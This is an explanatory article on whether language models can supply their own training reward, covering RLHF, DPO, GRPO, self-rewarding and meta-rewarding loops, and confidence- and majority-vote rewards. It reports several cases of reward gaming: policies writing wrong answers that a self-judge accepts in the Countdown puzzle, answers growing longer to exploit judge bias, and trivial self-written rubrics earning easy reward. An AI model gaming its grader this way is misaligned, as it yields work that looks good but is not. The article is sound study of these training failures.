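# Can a language model learn its own reward function? Self-reward and model critics in training

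## Rewards, reward models and critics: the basic terms

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, based on the text before it. Developers first train it to predict text from the web. At that stage it tends to continue documents rather than answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which may produce further questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. More training turns the network into an assistant. Much of that training uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program makes attempts, receives a number called the reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned higher rewards. For the first widely used chatbots, the reward came from people through a second model trained on their comparisons of responses.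 Researchers have since asked whether a language model can supply the reward itself, and whether one model's criticism can be used to train another.

### How a reward changes a model

The model in training goes by the name of policy: a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. Whatever assigns an answer its number is the reward function. In one training step the policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, the reward function scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In slightly simplified notation, Lambert's core formula for the adjustment is

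$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the sampled answer, $\theta$ the weights and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is how far the answer's reward is above or below the usual reward for that prompt. The update makes the answer more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative.

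The optimiser receives only scores, and only for answers that the policy produced. This formula does not include the right answer, so any error in the scoring directly affects how the weights are updated.

In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A helpful explanation or a readable summary has no built-in score, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to create one.

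### Learning a reward from human comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune the language model on example answers. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of its answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, an earlier model whose method OpenAI also used for ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, with people ranking four to nine answers to each, and about 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

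A comparison is not yet a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that people choose the better-scoring answer more often, but not always:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the first wins with probability $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. A difference of 3 gives 95%.

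The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice people made. The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores it one point below. The formula treats all disagreement between people as noise around a single scale. This is a strong assumption, though Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

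### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A reward model is reliable only on text somewhat like the text it trained on. A policy that raises the score without limit will leave that territory, and the score can then go up while the answers get worse, a failure known as overoptimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

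$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over answers sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. It is zero when the two policies agree. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the new policy is penalized for moving away from the old one.

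This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and moving the reward inside the logarithm leaves a constant minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the right-hand side. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is the right-hand side.

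Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference policy gives A 20% and B 80%, and their rewards are 2 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A 40.5% and B 59.5%. With $\beta = 0.5$, A rises to 65%, and with $\beta = 0.1$, to more than 99.9%. The reward multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero, and a very rare answer needs a very large reward to become common. This limit matters for the argument over whether self-reward can add anything new.

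### DPO, GRPO and the implicit reward

For real language models nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets round this by reading the solution backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Developers can then train the policy directly on the comparisons with the same kind of loss used for a reward model, replacing the reward with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. DPO needs no separate reward model, and its basic form needs no sampling during training. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is larger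 when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order.

The policy is therefore itself a reward model. In the example with two answers, A went from 20% to 40.5%, a log-ratio of 0.70, and B went from 80% to 59.5%, a log-ratio of −0.30. The difference is 1, which equals the gap between the original rewards of 2 and 1. The policy still produces B more often than A, but its implicit reward is higher for A because it measures how much training changed an answer's probability rather than the probability itself. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in this form. The two differ at most by a shift that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

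*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps the sampling and simplifies the advantage. For each question the policy samples a group of answers, 64 in that work, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four, if one answer gets a reward of 1 and the others 0, the successful answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the rest −0.58. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward on that question. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move a probability, and it includes the KL penalty as a separate term. In DeepSeek's experiment, with a learned reward model as the grader, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on the school word problems of the GSM8K benchmark and from 46.8%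 to 51.7% on the competition problems of MATH. GRPO works with any source of scores, which is one reason it is so common in work on self-reward.

### Three things "learning its own reward" can mean

A model can learn a reward function from human comparisons of responses, either explicitly as a reward model or implicitly through DPO. In this sense a language model can learn its own reward function, but its content comes from the people who made the comparisons.

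A model can also apply a standard that somebody else has set. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) wrote a five-point scale in words, with one point each for qualities such as relevance and coverage, and had a model use it to score its own answers. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The model's judgement also relied partly on human data, because they had first fine-tuned the model on 1,630 example evaluations, keeping only those whose scores agreed with human rankings.

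A model can also choose the standard its answers are judged by. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model first writes a rubric (a list of criteria for the question) and then an answer, and part of the reward depends on how well the answer meets those criteria. The paper notes that the model could earn an easy reward by writing a few trivial criteria, so the method adds a second reward for meeting a rubric from an existing dataset.

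Claims about self-reward often shift from one of these meanings to another. Evidence that a model applies a five-point scale well doesn't show that it would have written a good one.

### Who or what gives the score

Graders differ in whether they share weights with the policy, and in whether they change during training.

The policy can grade itself, directly or through a copy. In *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, a copy of the policy compares each sampled chain of reasoning with the others in its group. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the average is the self-critique reward. The method weights this reward and adds it to an outcome reward for a correct final answer. When every answer in a group is correct, they all receive the same outcome reward, but the comparisons can still give them different self-critique rewards. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey,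 warns that using one model as both policy and grader makes it harder to ensure that the rewards are accurate.

RLHF usually uses a frozen second model as the grader. This gives the policy a fixed target, but as the policy changes during the run, it may produce kinds of answer that were not in the grader's training data. Co-training addresses this by updating the grader in the same run. *DeepSeekMath* includes such a variant, which keeps training the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% older data.

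An outside check, such as an answer key, a set of tests for a program, or a proof checker, grades an output without relying on a model's judgment. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as keeping the RLHF objective and replacing only the reward model. Developers also combine graders. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model, uses outside checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

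The choice of grader can determine whether training works at all. *RLVP* (2026) compared graders that looked for rule violations in a model's attempts, on tasks where every attempt failed and the outcome alone gave no signal. Training with a fixed, programmed rule succeeded on every run. A critic built from the policy itself caught every violation that the rule caught, but the policy learned nothing from it. A frozen critic failed in the same way, which suggests that changes to the critic during training were not the cause. The paper attributes the failure to a false-alarm rate of about 6%. It also tested the self-critic on questions of intent, which programmed rules cannot assess. There the critic was useful for detecting violations offline but collapsed as a training reward. The paper concludes that such a critic makes a poor training reward whether or not a rule is easy to specify, and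 whether or not the critic can detect the violation.

### Judges, critiques and two kinds of critic

An LLM judge is a language model that receives a question, one or more answers and usually some criteria, and returns a score or a ranking. Some judges are ordinary models with a suitable prompt, while others are specially trained. A reference-based judge also receives a correct answer to compare with, while a reference-free judge has to rely on its own ability to assess the answer. Rewriting the prompt can be enough to change a judge's criteria, whereas changing a reward model's criteria requires new comparisons and new training. However, Lambert notes that prompted judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on benchmarks for reward models.

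A judge's score is a single number that an optimiser can use directly. A critique is text, so it can identify the line where a proof goes wrong or the case that a program misses, which a single number can't do. But the formulas above need a number, so critiques must be converted before training. For example, the critic can end with a verdict, or the policy can revise its answer using the critique and then learn from the revision.

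A language model that writes such criticism is called a critic, but the word has an older, different meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, such as the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) common in early RLHF, the actor is the policy and the critic is a value function, a network that predicts how much reward is still to come from an unfinished answer. If a correct solution earns 1, a value of 0.3 halfway through means that the policy is expected to succeed from there about 30% of the time. This prediction serves as a baseline for the advantage, which makes learning steadier. The value function is trained on rewards assigned by some other function, so it has no standard of its own. GRPO removes this kind of critic and uses the group average as the baseline instead. *AudioRSI* mixes the two vocabularies by using the terms actor and critic for a system whose critic judges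 reasoning.

### Why developers want to replace human labels

Cost is the most obvious reason to use labels from a model instead of people. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. At those prices, a million comparisons, roughly the number in the published recipe for the open model Tülu 3, would cost at least a million dollars from people and under ten thousand from a model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but more biased, and a model can learn a consistent bias during training.

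The other reason is that people cannot assess some answers. Yuan and colleagues argue that human preferences may limit what a model can learn from a reward model, and that models with superhuman abilities will need superhuman feedback. Cheap labels do not solve this problem. If people cannot tell which of two answers is better, they will also have trouble checking whether a model judge can.

Researchers have taken five main positions on what models can contribute in place of people:

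- A model can grade its own answers, train on the grades, and become better at both answering and grading.
- Self-reward only moves probability towards answers that the model already favours, so it can make a model more consistent but cannot teach it anything new.
- People should write down the principles and leave it to a model to apply them, as in the Constitutional AI method of the company Anthropic.
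- A separate critic should write criticism of the answers, because an explicit account of what is wrong helps people and models more than a bare score.
- Writer and critic should train against each other, so that each has to improve as the other does.

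## The case that a model can grade itself and improve

In ordinary RLHF, developers freeze the reward model before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't improve as the policy does. Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University argue that this limits progress, because the policy can only become as good as the reward model allows, and the reward model is itself limited by the human comparisons used to train it.

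Yuan and colleagues' method relies on a language model's ability to judge by following instructions. A request to score an answer out of five is an ordinary prompt, so training that makes a model better at following instructions in general should also make it a better judge. A better judge picks better training pairs, and the next version of the model then improves at both following instructions and judging. Yuan and colleagues call this a virtuous circle, although they expect the gains to level off in practice.

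A model can improve by grading itself only if its grades are right often enough that training on them helps. Getting better at answering also has to make the model better at judging, because the self-judged rounds contain no training on judgements.

### The original loop, step by step

Yuan and colleagues started from Meta's open model Llama 2 70B, before it had any assistant training. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset, and on the 1,630 example judgements. People had ranked the Open Assistant answers but had not written scores or justifications, so a version of the model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 answers wrote the judgements. The researchers kept only those that agreed with the human rankings. The most common score was 4, and the model gave it so often that they also discarded some of the judgements with that score.

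Each round after that has four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts modelled on the existing ones.
2. The model in training samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, and the average becomes the reward. The judging prompt adds up the points of the five-point scale and asks for a short justification before the score.
4. The best and worst answers to each prompt form a pair for DPO. If their scores are equal, the pair is dropped.

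If the four answers have average scores of 4.33, 4, 3.67 and 2.67, the model is trained to prefer the first over the last, and the other two are not used. The losing answers matter. When Yuan and colleagues added only high-scoring answers to the training data, the model did not improve.

The paper counts three iterations, but the first is supervised fine-tuning, so the model graded itself in only two. Those two rounds used 3,964 and 6,942 pairs. The process also relied on other models. A separate fixed model wrote the prompts, and the researchers used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop training.

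### Better answers, and slightly better judgements

On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Yuan and colleagues report that their model won 9.94% of these comparisons after supervised fine-tuning, 15.38% after one round of training on answers it had scored itself, and 20.44% after two. The last score was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19%) and a 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). In direct comparisons, the final model beat the model from the first round on 47.7% of prompts and lost on 12.5%, with the rest tied.

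The researchers tested the model's judging on answers that people had ranked and that the model had not trained on. After fine-tuning on the 3,200 answers alone, the model agreed with the human order on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the example judgements raised agreement to 78.7%, and the two self-judged rounds raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Judging therefore improved without direct training, as the argument predicts, but the two self-judged rounds added 3 percentage points, compared with 13.6 from the example judgements, which depend on human rankings.

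The wording of the judging prompt made an even larger difference. The model fine-tuned on answers alone agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs with the additive prompt, but on only 26.6% with a prompt that described the five scores as multiple-choice categories. People wrote both prompts, so much of the judge's quality came from a choice the model did not make.

### Was it only length?

The average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. Model judges tend to score long answers higher, so the policy may have learned to write more because its own scoring favoured length, and GPT-4's scores in the test may have had the same bias. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have affected the results. They also ran a blind human comparison, which also favoured the later versions, but it covered only 50 prompts and the raters were the researchers themselves.

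Results in mathematics and reasoning were weaker. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 over the two rounds, compared with a rise from 8.55 to 9.10 for the other categories. On GSM8K, which has an answer key, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The researchers suspect that their seed prompts contained too little reasoning. They also conclude that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Critics of self-reward later made this acknowledged limitation central to their case.

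A later rerun is a better test of the length problem. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three self-judged rounds on the smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct and reported both the ordinary AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the advantage of longer answers. The ordinary rate rose in every round, from 16.1% to 26.1%, 27.2% and 28.4%. The length-controlled rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell to 24.8% and 24.0%, while the average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. On this model, the first round brought a modest improvement and the next two mostly made answers longer. On Mistral-7B, a weaker starting model, the length-controlled rate rose from 10.7% to 12.6% but was back at 10.7% after the third round.

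### Training the judge as well

Some of the same researchers traced the early saturation to the judge. The original loop trains the model to answer, on the assumption that its judging will improve too. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; first released in July 2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, which compares the model's own judgements. The same model acts as answerer, judge and meta-judge.

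In each round, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every answer eleven times. For each prompt, the method picks the answer whose scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge compares two judgements of that answer at a time, using the scoring rules, and chooses the more accurate one. It sees each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever text comes first. A Bradley-Terry-style fit then ranks the judgements, and the best and worst become a DPO pair. The model trains on these pairs alongside the usual pairs of answers.

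Wu and colleagues also changed how the loop picks answers, to limit their length. It picks the shortest answer that scores close to the best as the winner, and the longest that scores close to the worst as the loser. If the scores range from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is a fifth of that range, any answer that scores at least 4.6 can be considered for the winner.

The meta-rewarding experiment started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0. After fine-tuning on the example judgements from the original work and four rounds of meta-rewarding, the model reached 39.4%, and its answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. The same loop with length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult questions, the model scored 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3%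 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

The evidence that the model became a better judge is mixed. Wu and colleagues measured how often its preferences matched those of a strong GPT-4 model. After two rounds, agreement was 61.6% with the meta-judge and 54.9% without it. After four rounds, the figures were 64.5% and 64.4%. Training the judge seems to have prevented an early dip in agreement but not to have produced a better judge in the end.

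The meta-judge also developed its own bias towards high scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those preferences pushed the judge's average score from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which leaves little room to distinguish a good answer from a better one. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and report that the meta-judge's bias towards judgements in one position hindered further progress in the third. Nothing in the method trains the meta-judge to be accurate, so the original problem with the judge now applies to the meta-judge.

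### Two judges inside one model

A model trained with DPO contains two reward models, the judge that answers a scoring prompt and the implicit DPO reward. If self-reward works as intended, both should usually give the same answer the higher score.

Zhou and colleagues found that the two judges disagreed on about half of all pairs in every round, on both old and new training data, which is as often as they would disagree if one of them chose at random. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, the prompted judge based on Mistral-7B was right only about 50% of the time, and the one based on Mistral-7B-Instruct about 60%. The weaker model's training pairs were therefore close to random, which would explain why the original loop improved it so little.

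For Mistral-7B, the implicit reward worked better than the prompted judge. When the implicit reward chose the training pairs, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.7% to 14.2% over three rounds. A separate reward model trained on outside preference data reached 15.9%. But a stronger outside grader does not always do better. Wu and colleagues tried a 34-billion-parameter reward model in the first round of their loop, and it did worse than the 8-billion-parameter model judging itself, perhaps because it favored long responses more.

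Zhou and colleagues address this by training the two judges to agree. For each pair of answers, they use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the two implicit rewards into a probability that the first answer is better. The prompted judge also gives a probability, averaged over two prompt wordings and both orders of the answers. When either judge is at least 70% confident, an extra loss pulls the other towards it. Another term rewards confident predictions, since the judges could otherwise agree by both predicting 50%. Zhou and colleagues then train the model with DPO only on pairs for which both judges choose the same winner.

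With this method, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9% on Mistral-7B and from 22.1% to 35.0% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Zhou and colleagues checked the labels against RewardBench and found that those on which both judges agreed were more accurate than those of either judge alone. The method therefore works partly by filtering out the pairs the model is least able to judge. Agreement still does not guarantee that the judges are right, especially when they share weights and training pushes them to agree.

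### A reward model that labels its own data

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) applies self-training to a separate reward model. The model trains on 15% of a human preference dataset and labels the rest. It then retrains on the pairs about which it is most confident, and the process repeats. At first, these are pairs in which it gives one answer more than a 55% chance of being good and the other less than 45%. When too few of those remain, it uses pairs whose probabilities differ by at least 0.3. The loop stops when there are not enough pairs of either kind.

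Across four datasets and three models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points over the starting reward model. It ended within 0.3 points of a reward model trained on all the human labels, which is a strong result for saving labels. The first loop added 4.5 points on average. The second added the least of any loop, and in one case it reduced accuracy. The researchers explain that more easy pairs taught the model little. Accuracy improved again when the third loop moved to harder pairs. On a dataset of programming questions, where the starting reward model was already nearly as good as one trained on all the labels, the procedure added only 2.4 points.

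Huang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that the starting reward model is right more than half the time, both overall and on its confident labels. Below that level, retraining would amplify its errors. Their setting is also easier than the original self-rewarding loop. The reward model labels answers from an existing dataset, and they train the policy only once, after the reward model is finished, so no policy is being trained toward answers the reward model overrates while it is still learning. They suggest using a better policy to generate new answers for the reward model to label, but did not test this because of the cost.

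All of these methods reduce the human contribution, but none eliminates it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that many self-trained judges still use initial supervised training, human-written prompts or a judging format designed by people. It also describes Self-Taught Evaluators, a method that needs no human rankings. The method builds a good and an inferior answer to the same instruction, so the right verdict is known in advance. It then trains the judge on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning reaches the right verdict.

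### Puzzles and integrals with a formal check

In open-ended conversation, researchers can check a self-judge only against people or other models. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, chose tasks where a program can check the answer, and hid that check from the policy. Their method, RLSR, uses GRPO to train the policy, Qwen 2.5 7B, on verdicts from a frozen copy of the same model. This judge receives the question and the final answer, without the reasoning, and returns "correct" or "incorrect".

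One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. Checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic, so it should be easier than finding one, which takes search. The researchers tried four judging prompts. With three of them, the policy learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its true performance suffered. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the judge kept rejecting wrong answers. That run and one trained on the formal check both improved by about 20% over the starting model, with similar learning curves.

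This is probably the clearest evidence that self-judging can replace an outside check. But Simonds and colleagues repeatedly revised the prompt to reduce false positives, and they used the formal check to see which runs had gone wrong. Without that check, they would have seen high rewards in all four runs and had difficulty telling which to trust.

On simple integration problems, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones, yet the policy kept improving. With errors at that level, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so the average update still favors correct answers. The judge's false-positive rate did gradually rise, however. In *RLVP*, a false-alarm rate of about 6% coincided with a complete failure to learn, so a judge's error rate alone does not determine whether it can train a policy.

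The researchers then let the model generate its own practice problems by varying questions from the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a university contest. After training on these with its own verdicts, the model scored 43% on the exam, an 8% improvement, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. It then stopped improving, which Simonds and colleagues attribute to the frozen judge. The exam has only 20 questions, so the improvement amounts to fewer than two questions. The practice problems were also closely related to the test.

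A larger gain came with GPT-4o as the judge. A version of the Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model went from 50% to 67% on the same exam, although GPT-4o could solve only 42% of the problems itself. The Qwen model was still improving when the researchers stopped training because of the cost. This is not self-reward, but it supports the premise that a judge can be useful without being the better solver. GPT-4o was also much less sensitive to the wording of the judging prompt and harder to exploit, which gives some reason to expect self-judging to work better as models get stronger.

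### How many rounds the gains last

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent. The starting point is the model fine-tuned on example judgements, before any self-judged round.

| Method | Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 | not run | Zhou and colleagues |
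| Training two judges to agree | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 22.1 | 28.8 | 34.8 | 35.0 | not run | Zhou and colleagues |
| Original loop with length control | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 | Wu and colleagues |
| Meta-rewarding | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 | Wu and colleagues |

With the repairs, the loop was useful for two, three or four rounds instead of one. Only meta-rewarding still produced a clear gain in its last round, and none of these studies included a fifth. All the models in the table are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these counts may be too low for current models.

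*TPMM-DPO* (2026) suggests that the repeated training is itself part of the problem. In its experiments, the length-controlled win rate of ordinary iterative DPO against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. Replacing the reference model with a weighted blend of earlier versions kept the rate rising, to 38.8% in the third round. The reference model anchors each update, so a better one can prevent some of the decline without changing the judge.

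A better anchor doesn't help if the grades are poor. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compared graders on GSM8K questions that a model already answers correctly, where an answer key can no longer separate good attempts from bad ones. With DPO, a strong outside judge raised accuracy on the full test by 7.7 percentage points, the model's own judgements raised it by 1.5, and random scores lowered it by 0.1. With a different training loss, the model's own judgements lowered accuracy from about 68% to 55%. After comparing the self-judge's rankings with the strong judge's, the paper concluded that the self-judge's signal was actively misleading. *AudioRSI* (October 2026) uses a more cautious method that keeps an outcome reward alongside the self-critique.

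### Reading the reward from the model's probabilities

A model can also score an answer without a judging prompt. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis of iterative self-reward, defines the reward as the logarithm of the answer's probability under the current model, $r_t(y\mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. Unlike the implicit DPO reward, which carries information from earlier preference labels, this reward reflects only what the model currently favours.

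The solution to the KL-penalised objective shows what such a reward does. If the current model is also the reference, the best next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. A model that gives answer A 20% and answer B 80% moves to 6% and 94% after one round, and to 0.4% and 99.6% after two. The reward rises in the same way whichever answer is correct, but the model becomes more reliable only if B is correct. If A is correct, the model almost never gives the right answer after two rounds.

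## The case that self-reward only strengthens what a model already believes

Rewarding a model with the log-probability of its own answers makes likely answers more likely, whether or not they are correct. Sceptics argue that this is true of every intrinsic reward, meaning any reward computed from the model's confidence or from agreement among its answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version of this argument in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, with a derivation and a large set of training runs.

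### Rewards from confidence and from agreement

Intuitor, a method that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards self-certainty. At each position in an answer, the model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of coming next. Self-certainty measures how far this distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, in which every token is equally likely, and averages over the answer:

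$$r_{\text{SC}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$.

Other methods use negative entropy. The entropy $H$ of a distribution is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it:

$$r_{\text{H}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

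Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If all four are equally likely, self-certainty is 0 and entropy is 1.39. If one token has 70% probability and the others have 10% each, self-certainty is 0.43 and entropy is 0.94. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, self-certainty is 2.08 and entropy is 0.17. Rewards for high self-certainty and low entropy therefore both go up as the model becomes more certain, whether or not the favoured token is right. A third confidence reward is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which equals the log-probability of the whole answer divided by its length.

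TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses agreement instead. The model answers each question several times, and the most common final answer serves as a provisional answer key:

$$r_{\text{MV}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ ends in the most common final answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If five of eight attempts at a problem give the answer 12, those five get a reward of 1. Researchers call this a majority vote, although the winning answer only has to be the most common one. The method needs final answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics much better than essays or code.

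### The majority-vote update

He and colleagues derive the effect of a majority vote from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, with the current policy as the reference. The reward is either 1 or 0, so the update multiplies the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and every other response by 1, then rescales. If $p_k$ is the total probability of the majority answer after $k$ updates, then

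$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\, e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p_k)}$$

Put differently, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, $p_k/(1-p_k)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$.

Suppose the majority answer starts with 60% of the probability and $\beta = 1$. Its odds are 1.5, and each update multiplies them by about 2.72. The first update raises the odds to 4.08, which is a probability of 80%, and the next two raise the probability to 92% and 97%. These figures are the same whether or not the majority answer is correct. If it is correct, accuracy rises from 60% to 92% in two updates. If it is wrong and the right answer has the other 40%, accuracy falls from 40% to 8% over the same two updates.

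The update also treats all responses with the same final answer alike. A sound derivation and a lucky guess keep their relative probabilities, so the vote does not train the model to favor better reasoning.

He and colleagues checked this on four maths problems, using 1,024 samples per vote. The most common answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the probability. After 50 training steps, the same answer had between 98.5% and 99.8% on every problem.

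### What the sharpening theorem proves

He and colleagues state a theorem about the update, giving conditions under which the majority answer's probability approaches 1, with the remaining error shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each step. The conditions in the main text are that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. These conditions don't guarantee the result, because a probability can rise at every step and still level off at, say, 70%.

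The proof in the appendix relies on a stronger condition: each training step must cover at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the full update. If that fraction is always $\eta$, the error $\epsilon_k = 1 - p_k$ eventually follows

$$\epsilon_{k+1} \approx \left[1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})\right]\epsilon_k$$

This equals the stated rate only for full updates ($\eta = 1$), and then only in the limit. In the example above, the first full update leaves 49% of the error, the second leaves 42% of what remained, and later ones approach $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. If each step covers only a tenth of the distance, each late step leaves about 94% of the error. Real training takes partial steps, so the theorem is better evidence for where training ends up than for how quickly it gets there.

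The derivation also assumes that the reference policy changes along with the model. If the reference stayed at the starting model, as is usual in RLHF, the probability of the majority answer in the example would stop rising at 80%.

He and colleagues offer a proof sketch for the other intrinsic rewards, but it assumes that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. Self-certainty doesn't meet this assumption. It measures how concentrated the model's predictions are at each token, and they can be very concentrated even when the response is improbable. He and colleagues acknowledge that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. Their claim that all intrinsic rewards sharpen therefore rests mostly on experiments when applied to Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as its reward.

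### Training runs that rise and then fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with an answer key. They tested both versions on three sets of competition problems. Early in training, the majority-vote version matched or beat the answer-key version. After that, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the model's answers increasingly agreed with each other but were wrong.

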